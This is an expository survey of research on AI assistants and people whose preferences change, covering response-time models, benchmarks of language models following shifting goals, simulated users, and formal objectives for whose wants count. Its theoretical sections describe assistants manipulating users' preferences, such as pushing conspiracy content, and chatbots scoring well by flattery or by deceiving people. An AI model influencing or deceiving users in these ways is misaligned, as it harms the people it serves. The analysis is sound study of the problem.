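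A person whose answers change may not have had a preference to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The paper distinguishes such answers from preferences that people construct on the spot, answers that reflect faults in the question, and genuine preferences. A genuine preference should usually stay the same when the question is repeated later and reworded. But repeating a question won't expose every problem, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently even if the researchers meant something else.

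Asking how strongly people prefer an option may help tell a real change from noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They chose the same response in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. Stronger preferences were more stable, as expected, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

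Psychologists have long had trouble separating noise from change. In a common experiment, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the other's to fall, which researchers took as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, draw attention to a flaw that Chen and Risen had found in this method. Someone who slightly prefers one picture but happens to rate both 6 out of 10 will probably choose that picture, and may later rate it 7 and the other 5 even though their taste hasn't changed. Researchers had used the method for about 50 years, and some kept using it after the criticism.

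### What response times add

How long someone takes to choose can show how strong their preference is. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a standard model from psychology called drift-diffusion. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one of the two options. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to the difference in reward, $d$, so people with stronger preferences usually decide faster. If $z$ is $+1$ for one option and $-1$ for the other, and $t$ is the time taken, then

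$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh(d/2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

| Difference in reward, $d$ | Chooses the better option | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.10 |

If a person's preference for healthy food weakened from 5 to 3, they would still choose it almost every time but would take about 50% longer to decide. An assistant that measured response times might therefore notice the change before the person chose fast food. A run of quick fast food choices would suggest a strong new preference, but a single quick one would be weak evidence, because in this model slips take as long on average as intended choices. The assistant couldn't use response times to tell a change of taste from the rule about work and home, since the person would choose fast food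 quickly at home in either case.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on people whose choices the model had not seen in training, rather than on people who changed. In simulations with new people unlike those in the training data, using response times raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model from 69.4% to 87.5%. With real food choices from 42 people, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 examples from a new group of participants.

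They also prove that a simplified transformer can't always learn a new person's rewards from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. This limit is specific to that transformer, because ordinary logistic regression can recover the rewards from enough varied choices if the Boltzmann rule is exactly right. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) makes the more general point that choices can't reveal preferences without assumptions about noise. It shows that response times that satisfy a certain condition can remove the need for those assumptions.

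The formula for $d$ uses averages, which Sun and colleagues' theory takes from many people with the same rewards. One person who keeps changing may not make enough choices between changes to estimate these averages. Response speed can also have other causes. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that quick choices signal strong preferences, but describes the relationship as complicated. In the kidney study, slower responses went with slightly less stable answers, as the theory predicts. But people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable responded faster than people whose answers alone were unstable, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that the faster group had thought less about their choices.

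### Labels that assume the answer

Even a model that uses all this evidence is hard to check, because nobody can observe the person's true state. To test how well their robot car tracked real drivers, the researchers behind *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* had to compare its estimates with values fitted to the recordings. The drivers' actions alone could not determine both their strategy $z$ and their belief $\phi$ about whether the car would give way, so the researchers chose the values that minimised

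$$\sum_{t}\Big[-\log \pi_H(a_H^t \mid s^t,\hat z^t) + \lambda_z\lVert \hat z^t - z_{tgt}(\hat\phi^t)\rVert^2 + \lambda_\phi(\hat\phi^t - b_y^t)^2 + C_{smooth}\Big]$$

Only the first term measures how well the values explain what the driver did. The second keeps the strategy close to the one the model predicts for someone with that belief. The third keeps the belief close to $b_y$, the belief the model predicts a driver would form from the car's movements, and the last discourages sudden jumps.

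The car's own filter also uses $b_y$ and the same link between belief and strategy. Suppose a driver is daydreaming and doesn't notice the car merging aggressively. The fitted label and the filter's estimate would both tend to move towards "this car won't give way", and their agreement would count as a success, although the driver's belief had not changed.

The reported errors are consistent with this concern. The average squared error in strategy was 0.01 to 0.02 for real drivers and 0.04 to 0.09 for simulated drivers, whose true values the researchers knew. The simulated drivers may have been harder to track because the researchers designed them to switch strategy abruptly. But the shared assumptions probably also made the results for real drivers look better.

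Predicting what drivers do next is a fairer test because it doesn't need the labels. The filter's predictions were about equally accurate with all three of BAIT's controllers. The study didn't compare these predictions with those of a filter that held $\phi$ constant, so it doesn't show that tracking a changing belief helped.

Tests for personal assistants can have the same problem. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses real activity histories that average about 400,000 tokens. It treats isolated contradictions as noise, but repeated ones can indicate a shift in what the user wants. Under that rule, five fast food meals at home could count as a shift, even if the person still ate healthy food at work.

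Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the hidden quantity themselves, as Reddy and colleagues did when they removed landmarks in the grid task. For example, an experimenter could pay people to build one thing, secretly tell half of them to switch partway through, and see whether the assistant detects the switch without raising false alarms about the others. The experimenter would know each person's assigned goal, but not their trust or taste, which an experimenter can try to influence but can't set.

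## Whether language models can follow a person who changes

A coding assistant built on a language model usually has no variable for the programmer's goal and no rule for how that goal might change. It has only the conversation so far, but it might still track changes in the goal. For example, if the programmer mentions a demo on Friday, the assistant could infer that tests now matter less. Researchers can check this more easily than they can check estimates of a real driver's beliefs, because they create the person, as a character in a story or a simulated user, and so know when that person's knowledge or goals change.

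A model may correctly answer questions about a character whose beliefs change, but fail to adjust its actions when a user says their goal has changed. Even a model that succeeds at both tasks may miss a change that the user never mentions.

### Reading about someone who changes

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and feel. Its test, DynToM, contains 1,100 stories. Each story follows two characters through five connected scenes and comes with 71 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the stories from plans that specified what would change and why.

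Ten models, including Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, correctly answered an average of 33.0% of questions about characters in stories, while graduate students scored 77.7% on a sample. GPT-4o did best, with 64.0%. It beat the students on questions about emotions, intentions and actions within a single scene, but on questions about how a character changed between scenes, it scored 44.5% to 55.6% and the students scored 73.8% to 78.7%. When the stories had seven scenes, GPT-4o scored 26% on changes between the third and fourth. Removing the later scenes raised this to 47%, so later events seem to have interfered.

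Newer models do much better. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) tested several on 1,420 of the questions, from 20 of the stories. Without special help, Gemini-3.8-Flash answered 84.35% correctly, ahead of GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also scored higher than the students, though they answered a different and much larger sample of questions.

Wang and Tong's own system, MMEA, scored 96.48%. It keeps an explicit human state. For each event, it builds up to about three interpretations that the character might have, and scores each one on 40 mental factors. It then combines the result with the character's past:

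$$M_{final} = (1-\lambda)\,M_{event} + \lambda\,M_{hist}$$

Here $M_{event}$ is the state that the latest event alone would produce, and $M_{hist}$ is a weighted average of earlier states. The weight $\lambda$ is at most 0.5, so earlier states never count for more than the latest event. Important events fade more slowly than minor ones. MMEA uses language models to fill in these states, so its score shows how well they perform when a program has them track changes step by step.

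MMEA and Gemini-3.8-Flash differed most on questions about why a character had changed. MMEA answered 97.5% of these correctly and Gemini-3.8-Flash 43.75%. The reported percentages are consistent with 320 such questions. If so, both systems answered around 96% of the other 1,100 correctly, and nearly all of MMEA's lead came from explaining changes. An assistant that knows the programmer no longer wants tests, but not why, can't tell whether to suggest them again after Friday's demo.

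An assistant may also need to remember what someone used to believe. If the programmer wrongly believed until Tuesday that the payments library ignored repeated requests, the code they wrote on Monday needs to be checked. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this kind of memory with DToM-Track, a set of 5,794 questions about conversations between characters played by a language model. In one conversation, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice.

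Six models averaged 63.9% on what a character believed after such a change, but only 27.7% on what the character had believed before it. Guessing would score 25%. The best model overall, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 71.3% on later beliefs and 40.9% on earlier ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1% on earlier beliefs, well below chance, so it was probably choosing the new belief rather than guessing. The other models were Mistral Large, Ministral 14B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 3B. All six were small or dated by March 2026, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

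### Goals revised out loud

A model that can describe a change may still fail to act on it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* by working backwards from ordinary single-prompt tasks to build conversations. One such task might be to book a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn.

1. A language model splits the task into what the user wants done (book a table) and the details (vegan, Brooklyn). This becomes the user's final goal.
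2. It invents earlier values for some details, such as New York instead of Brooklyn, for the user to revise later.
3. It invents an earlier, related task, such as finding a restaurant.
4. A scheduler spreads the details and changes over several turns, always ending with the original task.

The original answer is still correct at the end, so the software that checked the single-prompt task can also check the conversation. The user's state at turn $t$ is

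$$\mathcal{I}_t = (f_t,\ \mathcal{C}_t,\ \mathcal{C}_t^{rev},\ y_t)$$

where $f_t$ is the task, $\mathcal{C}_t$ its details, $\mathcal{C}_t^{rev}$ the details the user has mentioned so far, and $y_t$ the correct answer. Mentioning a new detail leaves the goal itself unchanged, as in Dai and colleagues' shopping test. Revising a detail changes $\mathcal{C}_t$, and switching tasks changes $f_t$, so these require a changing state. In the main test, the user did each of these twice and announced every change. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models solved from a single prompt and then in conversation.

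| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

GPT 5.1's zero is a misleading measure of how well it followed the user, because it often used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on looking through files. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200. There were only 50 coding tasks, so GPT 5.5's drop on them amounts to three tasks.

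In maths, most of the loss came from switching tasks. GPT 5.5 scored 97.0% after two revised details but 87.5% after two switches. In web search, it did worst when the user's goal stayed the same but the details arrived late. Its score then fell from 65% to 46%, compared with 62% after two switches. Some of the overall loss therefore comes from difficulty following a fixed goal that the user reveals in pieces.

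Tack and colleagues also tried to separate losing track of the goal from failing to act on it. After each turn of the maths conversations, they asked GPT 5.1 what the user now wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revised details and 82% after two switches. In the database task, they restated the full current goal to GPT 5.5 at every turn. This raised its score after switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single prompt. Perhaps two thirds of the loss came from losing track of the goal, and the rest from old material in the conversation getting in the way.

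### When new facts undo an old plan

Users sometimes state every fact but leave the assistant to notice that a plan no longer makes sense. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a beginner who wants a spreadsheet to track inventory. Over several turns, the user adds barcode scanning, a payment system, live updates across several locations and demand forecasting, then asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. The assistant recognises how complex the project has become but writes the timeline anyway. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the assistant should have rejected the deadline.

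TurnFlow has 490 scenarios of five kinds. The table shows the percentage of scenarios passed, overall and for three of the kinds. ANTH-O-4.6 and OAI-5.5 are the paper's abbreviations, presumably for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.5.

| Model | Keeping track of several requirements | Noticing that a request has grown too large | Returning to an unsettled decision | All five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
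| Kimi-K3 | 93 | 44 | 54 | 60 |
| ANTH-O-4.6 | 90 | 28 | 33 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91 | 34 | 30 | 53 |
| OAI-5.5 | 96 | 25 | 12 | 53 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Average of all nine models | 92 | 25 | 25 | 52 |

The fourth column covers the benchmark's "Goal Shift" category, in which the user moves from an open question, such as whether to relocate at all, to practical details, even though facts that have since come up rule out the plan. The models nearly always recalled these facts, as the second column shows, but rarely used them to question the plan.

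Chen and colleagues found that many of these failures disappeared when they put all the user's facts and the final question into one prompt. They suggest that a model sticks to the course of action set by its earlier replies. Adding a visible summary of the user's requirements raised OAI-5.5's pass rate by 7.3% on a subset of the scenarios, but no remedy raised the overall pass rate across models by more than 0.6%.

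The scenarios rest on a judgment about when an assistant should object. Human reviewers accepted 87 of 100 sampled scenarios on every criterion, but a user who understood the risks might still want the two-month plan. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a disagreement about what an assistant is for.

### Changes nobody announces

On Wednesday evening the programmer stopped asking for tests but didn't mention the client's call. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) test assistants on unannounced changes like this with a benchmark called Drift-Bench++. Simulated customers shop online, or ask a shop or an airline to change an order or booking. Each customer's first request has a flaw, such as a missing detail or a false assumption, and the customer's goal may change during the conversation. A customer who wanted black jeans might now want grey ones, or stop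 caring about the size. The assistant can find out by asking, or by proposing something that the customer rejects, but both use up the customer's limited patience.

The next goal depends on the current goal $I_t$, the patience left $b_t$, and the assistant's question $q_t$, if it asked one:

$$I_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid I_t, b_t, q_t)$$

A question about colour can make the customer reconsider the colour. The assistant's questions can therefore change the goal as well as reveal it.

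The researchers ran the benchmark with and without these changes. The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed with each of three strategies.

| Strategy | Online shopping | Shop orders | Airline bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks questions | 62 → 53 | 73 → 50 | 57 → 47 |
| Asks whatever it likes | 63 → 55 | 87 → 68 | 63 → 55 |
| Keeps a revisable list | 63 → 58 | 86 → 71 | 63 → 59 |

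In the last strategy, the model lists what the customer wants and replaces anything that later messages contradict. It also checks each proposal against the list and notes which questions worked in earlier conversations. Performance dropped least with this strategy when goals could change, which is some evidence that explicitly tracking the human's state helps, though the notes and checks may also have contributed. Using this strategy with changing goals, GPT-5.5 did best of five models on shop orders (80%) and airline bookings (70%) but worst on online shopping (48%). The other three were Qwen3.7-max, Doubao-2.0-pro and GLM-4.7.

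Zhang and colleagues also checked whether failed attempts would have satisfied the customer's previous goal. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the list, 74% of failures after a relevant change would have done so in shop orders, 42% in airline bookings and 8% in online shopping.

Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, since an assistant can't detect a change that the customer gives no sign of. But it can still suspect one. The goal-switching filters described earlier assign a lower probability to an old goal as time passes. If there are two possible goals and a 10% chance of a switch at each step, a filter that starts with a probability of 100% on one goal will put it at only 66% after five steps without evidence, which gives the assistant a reason to ask again. The list in Drift-Bench++, by contrast, changes only when new evidence arrives.

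### Whether simulated users change as people do

The users in all these conversations were simulated, and the results depend heavily on how they were simulated. Zhang and colleagues gave their customers five decision-making styles. On the same shop orders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the list had success rates ranging from 43% with "avoidant" customers to 78% with "dependent" ones, a larger gap than those between strategies. Judges could recognise the styles from the messages alone, but this shows only that the simulated customers behaved consistently.

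The same researchers examined 16,596 real sessions with a commercial AI agent. Among sessions where two automated judges agreed, 23.7% had some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. All four kinds of goal change in the benchmark also appeared in the real sessions. But the 23.7% covers every kind of misunderstanding, so it can't be used to set how often a simulated user should change their mind.

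Direct comparisons with real users suggest that simulated users are too easy to follow. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Better instructions and real examples did not make its messages much harder to tell apart from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers are more polite than real ones and give more specific information, which creates an "easy mode" for the assistant. The simulated customers also switch strategy more often. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that training a model specifically to imitate users helps. Its best simulator, UserLM-2.0, came closest to the way real users reveal and repeat parts of a task, but remained much wordier.

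Simulated users may also react too little to the assistant. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real users' replies to a chatbot with simulated replies at the same point in the conversation. Real users pushed back more when the chatbot challenged their view than when it endorsed it. This difference was much smaller for the study's main GPT simulator, which tended to repeat its request. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users. A simulator that hardly responds to a challenge is unreliable for studying how an assistant might change someone's mind.

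These comparisons concern how people talk and react, so they don't settle whether simulated goals change as real ones do. The benchmarks may be easier than real use in one way, because long, clear messages make a change easier to follow, and harder in another, because few real users would change or add to a request six times in seven turns. The experiment with secret switches suggested in the previous section would be a better test because it uses real people.

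Even that experiment would leave out changes the assistant causes. Drift-Bench++ includes them, but it uses a preset probability that a question will change the customer's goal. It also scores the assistant against the new goal, even when the assistant's own question prompted the change.

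## Whose wants count when the assistant can change them

Scoring an assistant against the customer's latest goal counts only the customer's final wants, even if the assistant's question changed them. This hardly matters when the choice is between black and grey jeans, but it matters more for Alice, who told her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food and then made one. Suppose the assistant knew exactly how her tastes would respond to anything it did. It could predict that soothing her worries about her health would leave her content with burgers, and that holding her to her first request would leave her healthier but annoyed. It would still have to decide whether to serve her earlier or later wants, because no prediction about her can settle that.

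### Two versions of Bob

Carroll and colleagues designed the DR-MDP, their model of a person whose reward function can change, to state this problem exactly. It consists of

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $S$ contains the states of the world and $A$ the assistant's actions. $\Theta$ contains the states the person could be in, and each state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how they judge the assistant, such as beliefs and emotions. The transition function $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ describes how both the world and the person change. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, which can score any step, including those that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, Alice can have a view today about what the assistant should do for her next year, when she may want something else.

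A policy is optimal with respect to one $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total when that $\theta$ scores all $H$ steps:

$$\pi^*_\theta \in \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

If some policy is optimal for every state the person could reach, the assistant can follow it without anyone choosing which state's wants should count. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

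In their main example, the assistant can at each step show Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

| | Assistant shows conspiracies | Assistant does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

No policy is best for both Original Bob and Converted Bob. Original Bob wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy content, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, while Converted Bob wants it to show him nothing else, even if he has stopped being one.

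One way to choose is to score each step by what Bob wants at that step. The original Bob judges the first conspiracy video, which scores −100, and the converted Bob judges the later ones, which score +100 each.

| Number of steps | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps on, the assistant does best by converting Bob straight away.

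Carroll and colleagues use a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, to argue against simply going by what the person wanted at the start. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. If an assistant motivates him to write, he finds that he hates the life and scores every further step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial wants will keep him writing anyway, for as long as it runs, because he was initially willing to be unhappy.

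### Eight ways to keep score

Deciding whose wants count means choosing $U(\xi)$, the score for a whole history, which was given in the rewriting proof. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices. The table shows what the assistant should do under each one, for Derek and for a Bob who starts out unconverted.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's wants at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
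| Final reward | Every step by their wants at the end | Convert him | Keep him writing until the last step |
| Initial reward | Every step by their wants at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the wants they would have had by then without the assistant | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but their wants must develop as they would have without the assistant | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
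| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by their current wants | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of wants that the designer trusts | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The argument for real-time reward is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Systems that recommend videos or posts come close to this objective when they maximise total clicks, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. But real-time reward can favour a change that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone scores each step of inaction at 5 and each step of influence at 0, and after being influenced would score them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but over ten steps, constant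 inaction earns 50, while influencing the person until the last step earns 185, because the influenced version scores both options higher.

Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often understand a decision better afterwards. It gives an assistant even more freedom to change people, because it ignores their earlier objections. It favours converting Bob even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob judges the result. In Derek's case, the highest-scoring plan keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of the years he hated. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to ordinary chatbot training, in which people rate a response after reading it. A chatbot can then score well by flattering the reader or leaving something out. The comparison assumes, among other simplifications, that a response changes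 the reader's wants as they read.

Initial reward seems to remove the assistant's motive to influence someone's later wants, because the score depends only on their initial ones. Derek shows that the assistant may still change those later wants while pursuing something else. It may also prevent changes that would otherwise happen. Carroll and colleagues imagine an Overcooked player who at first enjoys only delivering soup, but who comes to enjoy whichever job they do. A robot that served the player's initial wants would block them from putting an onion in a pot, in case they started to like it. A robot that maximised real-time reward would instead block the plates until the player took up onions, since each soup needs three onions and only one plate.

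Natural shifts reward lets people grow only as they would have without the assistant. Derek would have kept his ambition, so this objective also makes him a poet. Constrained real-time reward protects both men by ruling out any influence on their wants, but in most of the examples it recommends only doing nothing. A tutor that followed it couldn't get a student interested in chemistry. Both objectives also require defining what counts as doing nothing, which is hard for a news feed that has to show something. In another example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

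Myopic reward ignores the future, so the assistant has no reason to anger Bob now to gain his approval later. But the assistant still encourages Derek, who likes the encouragement at the time, and it would keep feeding Bob conspiracy theories if he already believed them. An assistant that can't plan ahead is also less useful.

Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right wants, as Tian and colleagues did by giving their robot knowledge of which tray was best. With Bob, the designer gets the result most people would want by trusting the original version of him rather than the converted one. One proposal is to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put a person in that condition and ask them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that better information deals only with changes that come from learning. When someone's values drift or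 are transformed by an experience, the new values need not be better informed than the old ones.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, avoids picking a version of the person. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total that version $\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$, a policy is allowed only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\pi_{noop}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, the assistant picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This can permit influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may push in either direction. It has no further basis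 for choosing between them. For Bob, showing even one conspiracy video makes things worse by his original standards, so only inaction passes. Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself, and the more the versions disagree, the less likely it is that anything else will.

### Why a richer model of the person doesn't settle it

A designer still has to choose whose wants count even if one fixed reward function $R(s,\theta,a)$ takes the person's state into account. When the assistant shows Bob his first conspiracy video, he is in one state before the step and another after it, and the function has to return a single number. If it returns original Bob's −100, and scores every other step by the person's state before that step, the designer has chosen real-time reward. If it returns converted Bob's +100, the assistant has a reason to convert him at once. The satisfaction score in Tsoi and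 colleagues' framework depends on the person's current state, so summing it over time is real-time reward for that part of the objective, whether or not anyone meant to choose it.

Knowing the exact scores doesn't settle whose wants count either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energised Diana scores them at +100 and −100, and would want the nudges even on days when she was tired. Bob's case has the same numbers and is mathematically identical. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. Others would leave Diana alone too, because they think she is entitled to a quiet evening.

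Someone who accepts real-time reward could reply that Bob's numbers must be wrong, because if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible, original Bob should score it far below −100. Over ten steps, he would have to score the first video below −800 for inaction to have the higher total. But if he may adjust his scores to get the outcome he wants, converted Bob can raise his in response, and there is no obvious point at which either should stop. Carroll and colleagues use this exchange to question whether scores from different versions of a person can be added at all. Adding them assumes that both versions use the same scale, which is hard to check when only one of them exists at a time.

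A designer also has to decide what counts as a change of wants. Someone who doesn't want breakfast because they have just eaten hasn't changed in any interesting way, and perhaps neither has someone who has only learned a new fact. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to model beliefs separately from wants where possible, but point out that the designer must then choose how to keep the assistant from raising its score by deceiving the person. One option is to score every step as the person would if their beliefs were correct.

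### Choosing for changing selves

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. When he does, she must either refuse him or break her promise to his younger self. Alice has put her assistant in much the same position as the wife. Parfit suggests that what we owe people depends partly on our view of personal identity. If identity over time is a matter of degree, it becomes easier to see the wife's promise as one made to someone else, so the older man can't release her from it.

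Pettigrew (2018) had long wondered whether to adopt a child, knowing that his current values might favour staying child-free while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he proposes treating himself as a collective of selves and choosing by a weighted average of what his past, present and future selves value. A simple way to apply this to Bob is to average the scores of his two versions. With equal weights, showing conspiracies averages 0 per step and doing nothing averages −45, so the assistant should convert him. It should leave him alone only if converted Bob's weight is below about 35%. The method therefore gives a definite answer once someone has set the weights, but that answer depends mostly on the weights chosen.

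That may be acceptable for a person making their own decision, because the weights are theirs to set. But an assistant that can change the person may also change the weights they would choose. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's account is a step forward but raise two further difficulties. If someone reconsiders the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce plans that contradict each other. And original Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about pleasing a future conspiracy theorist. If so, giving that future self a low weight counts the same attitude twice.

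The philosopher L. A. Paul is more pessimistic. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. Someone could have a reliable forecast that they would be happier with a child and still not know what having one would be like. Paul argues that such choices have no ordinary rational basis, and was not persuaded by Pettigrew's solution. If Paul is right, Alice might be unable to say which future she wants even with a perfect model of how she would change.

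Paul and Pettigrew have also written about nudges, which are small changes to how an institution presents a choice. A common test is whether the person judges afterwards that the nudge left them better off. Pettigrew takes up a worry that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised, that the person may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Bob's conversion would pass this test because he would approve of it afterwards. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's alternative is that the person should approve both before and after, and ParetoUD extends that idea from a single nudge to a long series of actions. ParetoUD therefore shares the drawback that nobody may nudge tired Diana, because she doesn't approve beforehand.

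### Limiting the change instead

A direct reply to the DR-MDP analysis comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction, and argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so the useful question is which kinds to allow. Their assistant tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, but may use only policies that meet certain constraints:

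- The person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values shouldn't come into lasting conflict.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- Their preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
- Factual errors that shape their preferences shouldn't get worse.
- When the assistant is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

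The second constraint has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob, once converted, would look back with satisfaction. The fourth does better because conspiracy content would probably make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana about anything. The scores leave out this difference, which gives the assistant a reason to treat the two cases differently. The fourth constraint doesn't help with Alice if she knows exactly what is in a burger.

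The third constraint limits the total difference between how the person develops under the assistant's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq B$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two states of the person, and $B$ is the total influence allowed. If the baseline is inaction and $B$ is zero, this comes close to constrained real-time reward, and if $B$ is large enough it permits Bob's conversion. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should vary. For example, a teaching assistant's baseline might be a human tutor. They also accept that limiting influence is wrong when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They do not specify the limits or the distance measure, and they acknowledge that the problem is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.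 The framework makes those decisions easier to see and argue about, but nobody has yet built an assistant that follows it.

### When everyone's values are moving

If assistants hold people to their earlier wants, the effects could extend beyond the people who use them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant and the values that suit society keep shifting. For one person and one assistant, the model is

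$$\dot V = \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda\,(V - M)$$

$V$ is the person's values, $M$ is the assistant's model of those values, and $E$ is the set of values that would currently serve the person best in society. A dot means the rate of change. The person learns from society at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its model at rate $\lambda$. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how strongly the assistant's behaviour pulls the person's values back towards $M$. Tomašev and colleagues call this "alignment strength", though it is a kind of influence.

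If $E$ moves at a steady speed, the person ends up $(\alpha+\lambda)/(\lambda w)$ time steps behind it. With the paper's default rates of $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the person is 20 steps behind if the assistant exerts no pull, 40 at the default pull of $\alpha = 0.1$, and 120 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The assistant's picture of the person stays just 10 steps behind them, whatever the pull. In what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, the person has no reason to use the assistant less, because they find that it understands them about as well as ever.

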